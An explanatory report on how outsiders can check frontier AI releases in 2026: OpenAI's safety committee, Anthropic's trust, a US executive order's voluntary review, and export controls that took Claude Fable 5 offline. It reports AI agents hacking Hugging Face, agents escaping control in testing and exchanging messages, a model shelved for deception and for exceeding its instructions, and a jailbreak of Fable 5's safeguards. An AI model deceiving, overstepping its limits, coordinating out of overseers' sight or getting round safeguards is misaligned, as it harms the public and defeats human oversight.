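In late 2022, however, Microsoft tried a GPT-4 version of Bing on users in India before the board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the episode in May 2026. She was a witness for Elon Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that its leaders had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders, Piedmont Exedra reported. Campbell did not think the model had been very dangerous, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

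Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had also described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the Indian trial had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version without prior review by the board. The board's response is much less certain. Kokotajlo said it did nothing to stop Microsoft from expanding the release, but that is one person's account. The companies have not published the board's rules or minutes, so Microsoft may have broken a binding promise or may have thought that a small trial didn't count as a deployment.

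### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's own committee has a firmer basis on paper. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that the other first members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

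OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later came to control a profit-making business. In October 2025 that business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for commitments set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Four of them concern who can stop a release:

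- The committee can require safeguards and can go as far as stopping a release. It can do so even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- It belongs to the nonprofit. The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and gets the information its directors get.
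- When they decide on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

The wording about risk thresholds matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds itself. Without that wording, management could narrow the committee's power by loosening the company's framework.

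OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right, though California is entitled to a copy. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that outsiders don't know what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" action. If the definition is narrow, few actions could need the committee's approval.

### How a charity regulator gets a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so state attorneys general take on that role. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

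OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta intervened, OpenAI proposed a structure that kept the nonprofit in charge. It wanted the transaction to go through without a fight, and the two officials used that to bargain for the committee's powers. The bargain gave them no right to stop a model themselves. Under the memorandum, California receives:

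- advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, with no fixed period;
- 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's right to appoint its directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state;
- meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, with "timely information" beforehand.

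Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. The California terms do not require OpenAI to report an upcoming launch, a failed safety test or a disagreement between the committee and management. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California Attorney General Rob Bonta can take it to San Francisco Superior Court. The attorneys general therefore influence releases indirectly, by protecting the position of people who can stop a release.

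Much of this leverage came from a single transaction. OpenAI's planned public share sale may provide another opportunity, and a coalition of critics has tried to use it. In May 2026 a member of the coalition, quoted by the Economic Security Project, called on Bonta to revisit the agreement before the sale.

### Delays, but no known veto

Testimony from the Musk trial is the best evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed others by asking for more data before its final review, and he recalled no pushback from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical of the company, rates it as compliant on this commitment.

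Still, management agreed to these delays, so they are weak evidence that the committee can overrule it. Kolter's testimony doesn't include the models' names or the length of the delays, which may predate the 2025 agreement. There is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a launch over management's objections.

The attorneys general have not publicly used the agreement to hold back a model either. California has pressured OpenAI in other ways since the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Bonta served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued both the company and the nonprofit, accusing them of endangering the public and misleading it about safety, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in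 new lawsuit* (2026).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on its first page, so the state could bring much the same case against an AI company not tied to a charity. An injunction could go further than the committee's halt power if a judge ordered changes to how OpenAI tests models internally. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If these allegations are right, a year of promised meetings had not given the state the information it needed.

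### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The outside check on Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, not a controlling charity. The trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023, is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects a majority of the board of directors, and stockholders elect the rest.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto a release. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous would have to persuade the directors to hold it back, or elect different directors. The directors could then overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one. This process could make Anthropic more or less cautious over several years, but it is badly suited to stopping a launch that is only days away. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

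But the trust can influence more decisions than OpenAI's committee can, because directors can decide how much to spend on safety research, or whether to train a model at all.

| Question | Deployment Safety Board | Safety and Security Committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Microsoft and OpenAI jointly | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | Trustees, through the directors they elect |
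| What triggers action? | A planned deployment above a capability threshold | A safety or security concern, even below OpenAI's thresholds | Nothing tied to a release |
| What can the outsider ask? | A review before deployment | Safeguards, a delay or a halt | A different board majority |
| What follows a refusal? | No known penalty | A breach of contract, and possibly a lawsuit by California | New directors, who can replace management |
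| Who can review the decision? | No published procedure | No published appeal; a San Francisco court hears disputes over the memorandum | No release decision exists to review |

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI said it had chosen not to release the model. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral".

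The public accounts suggest that management made the decision on the advice of its own staff, but the committee could still have played a part. Kolter's questions might have prompted further tests, or managers might have withdrawn a model they expected the committee to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is similarly unclear about an earlier two-week halt to some of the company's training. It says "we paused certain frontier training", which could mean that the committee voted for the pause or that the chief executive ordered it.

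An outsider could tell whether the committee or management had held back a model only from a record made at the time, showing when the committee acted and what management had recommended beforehand. The strongest evidence of the committee's influence would be a model that passed all of OpenAI's thresholds and still did not ship, because management would have had no reason under its own rules to hold it back. GPT-6.1 had failed the company's tests, so it does not provide that evidence.

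Who made the decision also matters for the next model. If management shelved GPT-6.1, different managers, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could decide differently next time. Jackson says OpenAI made a good decision but argues that no private company should be making it, since users were already promising to switch to Anthropic and competitors might be less careful. A committee decision would partly answer that objection, provided the committee is really separate from the company.

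### How separate the committee is

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The memorandum required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that condition on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He founded the Alignment Research Center and led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021. Christiano also joined the committee and may observe company board meetings without a vote, the OpenAI Foundation announced. He also advises CAISI, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

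Christiano's appointment gave the committee a member who can question the company's engineers on technical matters. But the agreement protects the committee better than it protects its members. It named Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring, and it doesn't require either state's consent to replace him. The board could replace a strict chair with a lenient one without triggering notice to California, because the notice requirement applies to changes in the committee's authority.

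Some directors also have money at stake. *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial documents showing that D'Angelo, one of the committee's first members, holds equity in the chip maker Cerebras. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to deal with such conflicts, but it is hard for anyone else to check what a director considered.

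About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) report on Kolter's testimony, but they work for the company rather than the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The committee could ask for more support, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

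Without staff, the committee learns mostly what the company tells it. As early as May, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees had noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. Its remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have asked for tighter testing, but only if it had known about the problem.

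If the company launched a model over the committee's objection, the nonprofit could enforce the contract or dismiss the company's directors. But most of those directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, thought this overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire. The nonprofit board has used its ultimate power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

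California could still sue to enforce the agreement, though probably not before the launch. If OpenAI hosts the model, a judge could order the company to take it down even after release.

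## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

In June 2026, the White House created a voluntary review of advanced AI models through Executive Order 14409. A developer may let the government examine a model before release, but nothing in the order stops the developer from launching it afterwards. This is a much weaker check than the one OpenAI accepted as a condition of its restructuring, which lets its safety committee hold back a model. Officials finished the detailed rules for the government review in August but did not publish them, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

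### What the order provides

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that announcement prompted Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Much of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. For example, it requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

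Section 3, which deals with releases, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models are above that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning its score.

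The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks would fall below it, although CAISI tests models for both abilities.

The NSA may also want early access to the models it judges so that its own staff can use them. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

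Under Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access, under confidentiality and security rules, for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, presumably by finding their own weak points before attackers have the same tool.

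Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including export control. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that thinks its review was late or unfair can't sue under the order.

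### How 90 days became 30

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

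Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. The draft was much weaker. The wording Lennett quotes said only that developers "would be able to" provide access, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90 days as mandatory testing. The draft also ruled out compulsory licensing, as the final order does. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks were therefore opposing a voluntary scheme, perhaps because they expected it to become compulsory later.

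Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order set the period at 30 days. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* described the cut from 90 days as probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle and few companies would volunteer to wait that long. The Congressional Research Service, however, raises the concern that the review may be too short to find the risks.

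In May, the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, had endorsed a milder proposal from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share with CAISI any models that have new kinds of abilities a few weeks before release. This would have needed no new legal authority, and the institute warned that any stronger choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. The final order's timing is close to the proposal's, but the order gives the main decision to an intelligence agency instead of CAISI.

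BGR also noticed that the May draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary, through that director. This may be a matter of protocol, but it brings in the cabinet member whose department also issues export controls.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. The law firm Arnold & Porter reached a similar view in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). But a company that releases several models a year would still notice the difference between one month and three.

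### What is known about the August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working procedure. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework.

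The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final or a draft.

The fullest account of the contents is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. All of it comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings or familiar with them. They told Axios that:

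- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term;
- it leaves out open models, and nothing in it should be read as restricting such models once they are out;
- during the 30 days, employees' access to the model would be limited, the model would sit in a high-security environment, and detailed logs would record who used it;
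- various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge;
- officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is odd because a check before release is most useful for open weights, which a company can't recall. It makes more sense if officials were judging which companies are ahead, because the American companies with a clear lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly sell closed models. It is unclear how officials would treat a company that planned to publish its weights but had not yet done so.

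The missing definitions matter because "national security risk" could cover much more than hacking, the only thing the order's benchmark measures, and "state-of-the-art" depends on what competitors have released. A model that qualifies as state-of-the-art in March may no longer qualify by June, so a company starting to train a model can't be sure whether it will qualify when finished.

Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that customers never received. Officials' preference for nearly finished models would avoid that problem, but a company that submits a model a month before launch has little time to retrain it. The company could still add filters or restrict accounts, but those measures would leave the model's underlying abilities in place.

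Axios doesn't specify whose employees would lose access. If the limits apply to government staff, they are an ordinary precaution against leaks. If they apply to the developer's own staff, the company might have to stop using its best model internally for a month, which would make volunteering much more burdensome.

Officials also told the companies they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later in August, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a left-right coalition had called for the framework to be published and pointed out that open-source developers were largely absent from the briefing.

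### A model's path through the review

Suppose a company has built a closed model called Heron. It wants to give Heron to a group of banks and power companies on 1 May and to all customers on 15 May.

In early March the company asks the government whether Heron is covered. The order doesn't name an office that takes such requests. Someone then has to run the classified benchmark. That normally requires access to the model, but the order's access rules apply to models that are already covered. The NSA director also has no deadline for making a decision. An exporter who asks BIS how to classify a product can expect an answer within 14 days, but the director could decide on Heron in a week or take two months. It is unclear whether that time would count towards the 30 days.

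The director decides on 25 March that Heron is covered, and the government gets access on 1 April. On 12 April its testers find that Heron can break into a simulated power company's network without help. Nobody outside the review can tell whether this counts as failing. The benchmark's threshold determines which models the government examines, so every covered model has already scored high. Neither the order nor any published account of the framework mentions a second threshold, above which a model would be too dangerous to release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't state what the 30 days are for. Press reports suggested that officials would use the time to find vulnerabilities and deal with them.

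The testers might want the company to add a filter and let them attack it, or they might want a shorter list of partners or a delay. It isn't clear who would choose among these, because the order has the NSA director decide whether a model is covered but gives no one the decision on what to do next. If the Treasury wanted banks to have Heron quickly and the NSA wanted another month, the public rules would not settle the disagreement. An export licence dispute, by contrast, goes up through named committees to the President.

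The government's 30 days end on 30 April. On 1 May, the company can give Heron to its partners whether or not the testers are satisfied, because the order gives the government no power to stop it. The company might still hesitate, since the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

It is less clear how the launch on 15 May fits the order's timeline. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. According to Just Security, there is no limit on how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model, so a company and the government could agree to restrict it to them indefinitely. Officials might also keep access after day 30 if the company agreed. A company that wanted to release a model directly to the public would have no obvious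 date from which to count back.

| Question | Answer under the order and what is known of the framework |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several officials reportedly share the review |
| What triggers action? | A developer's decision to submit a closed model, and a score above a classified threshold |
| What can the outsider ask? | Up to 30 days' access and a say in choosing trusted partners; any further requests are not public |
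| What follows a refusal? | No penalty under the order, though other laws remain available |
| Who can review the decision? | The order provides no appeal and no right to sue |

### Why the scheme is voluntary

The administration presents the voluntary design as a matter of principle. The order's opening section credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September Vance was still praising the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump gave a more practical reason that month, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models.

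Just Security argues that the White House could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Leading developers have reason to take part because they can help write the rules and gain some of the government's legitimacy. In Just Security's view, this will strengthen their hold on the market. But the Congressional Research Service says participants may face probing questions about a model's design and training data. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

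Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use such open-ended powers to influence what models may say. Lennett's report includes both remarks. The order has no penalty for refusing, so Sanders is right about companies that are prepared to refuse, but Thierer's concern applies to those that can't risk annoying the government. The Center for American Progress, which usually has little in common with R Street, agrees with Thierer that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

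Lawyers took the order seriously from the start. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form" but pointed out the substantial machinery it creates for reviewing models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that adds that time to its schedule has planned for a delay before any official has asked for one.

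### Why the framework is secret

The White House has not explained why it kept the framework private, and it did not answer when Semafor asked. Forlini could not tell whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

A good argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that developers who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hackers might learn which abilities worry the government most. But this doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. Officials could publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can object without revealing the test questions. The order requires classification only for the benchmarking process and leaves the administration free to publish the rest. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to do so "baffling".

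Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to check for errors. For instance, a benchmark might overstate a model's abilities because its simulated networks are too easy to attack. The developer could suspect this but would struggle to show it without seeing the tests.

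Another problem is that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though early access to a powerful model is valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving a model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but companies do have a reason to seek favour. Just Security reports that within a day of the signing, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

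### Developments since the autumn

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI. Conner also wrote the critique for the Center for American Progress. Several senators had already written to the administration for information.

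It is also hard to tell who takes part, because developers don't have to mention a government review when they announce a model. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but it did so under earlier arrangements because the agencies had not yet finished the framework.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House pact, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Microsoft attended the August briefing but did not sign the pact, so the list of signatories does not reliably show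 which companies have joined the review framework.

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the September promises. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

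These promises concern how companies supervise themselves and give the government no new period of access before a release. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still launch a model before its auditor reports on it.

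## The export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export law instead of the order's voluntary review, and Anthropic switched off two models it had launched that week. Public access to one of them resumed on 1 July, after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made promises about future releases. No court ruled on whether the department had the authority to do this.

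### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

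Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of those safeguards. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration then tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays a similar account from David Sacks, who said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and the company refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

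At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that a customer later claimed in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

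Lutnick had restricted access only for foreigners. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself, Quartz (2026) reported. He didn't mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Some secondary accounts date its return to 18 June, but Anthropic's own dates contradict this. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that four members of Congress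 sent Lutnick that day, also contradicts it by referring to the model's "continued unavailability".

### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. On that view, the timing mattered as much as the jailbreak, because defenders were not ready for what an attacker might do with the model.

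Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

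Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. More than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

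Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, but it is still good evidence that the reported examples gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have drawn out of Fable 5, whose underlying model was much more capable. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so a user could get past their outer edge and still be far from anything dangerous. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. Officials have not given comparable detail in public, so their claim about a cyber weapon is hard to test.

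### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers one known method, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a new one. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

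Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and censored basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the order, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), when a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled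 assessments and cited CAISI. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the letter went out, or it may have had concerns that Anthropic left out.

The company's promises went beyond the two models. It will give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter to the company recorded its agreement to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

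Anthropic says some of these commitments reflect work it was already doing. Still, the executive order only allowed the government to invite a company to share a model before release, whereas after the export letter the government had Anthropic's promise to do so.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" letter like those Commerce had sent to chip makers, but he was applying export law to people who typed questions into a model on someone else's server. That was lawful only if several conditions were met.

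Lutnick cited 15 CFR 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this choice because the restriction applied to foreigners from every country and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a basis in the public record for fearing that the model could be diverted to foreign intelligence services, given its reported hacking abilities. But it reports no known precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that fear.

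Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817, under which Commerce may set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress pointed out that the same section requires an interagency process and public notice, and asked whether the department had followed those requirements. Kessler later said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters work differently from licences. That may be right for the military-intelligence rule, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could use section 4817 without the process the members said it required.

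The model also had to be something the export rules control. They cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not say which items Fable 5 was supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

The hardest step is showing that anything was exported. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs on a server and sends back text, so she never receives the weights or sees the model's source code. If she instead lived in Boston on a work visa, the government would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to her. BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology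 isn't one either.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the position that remote access to software over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions, which companies have relied on since, were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

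Harvard Law Review also compares Fable 5 with ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. A Fable 5 user gets less than someone who holds a program's object code, because she has no copy of the model in any form.

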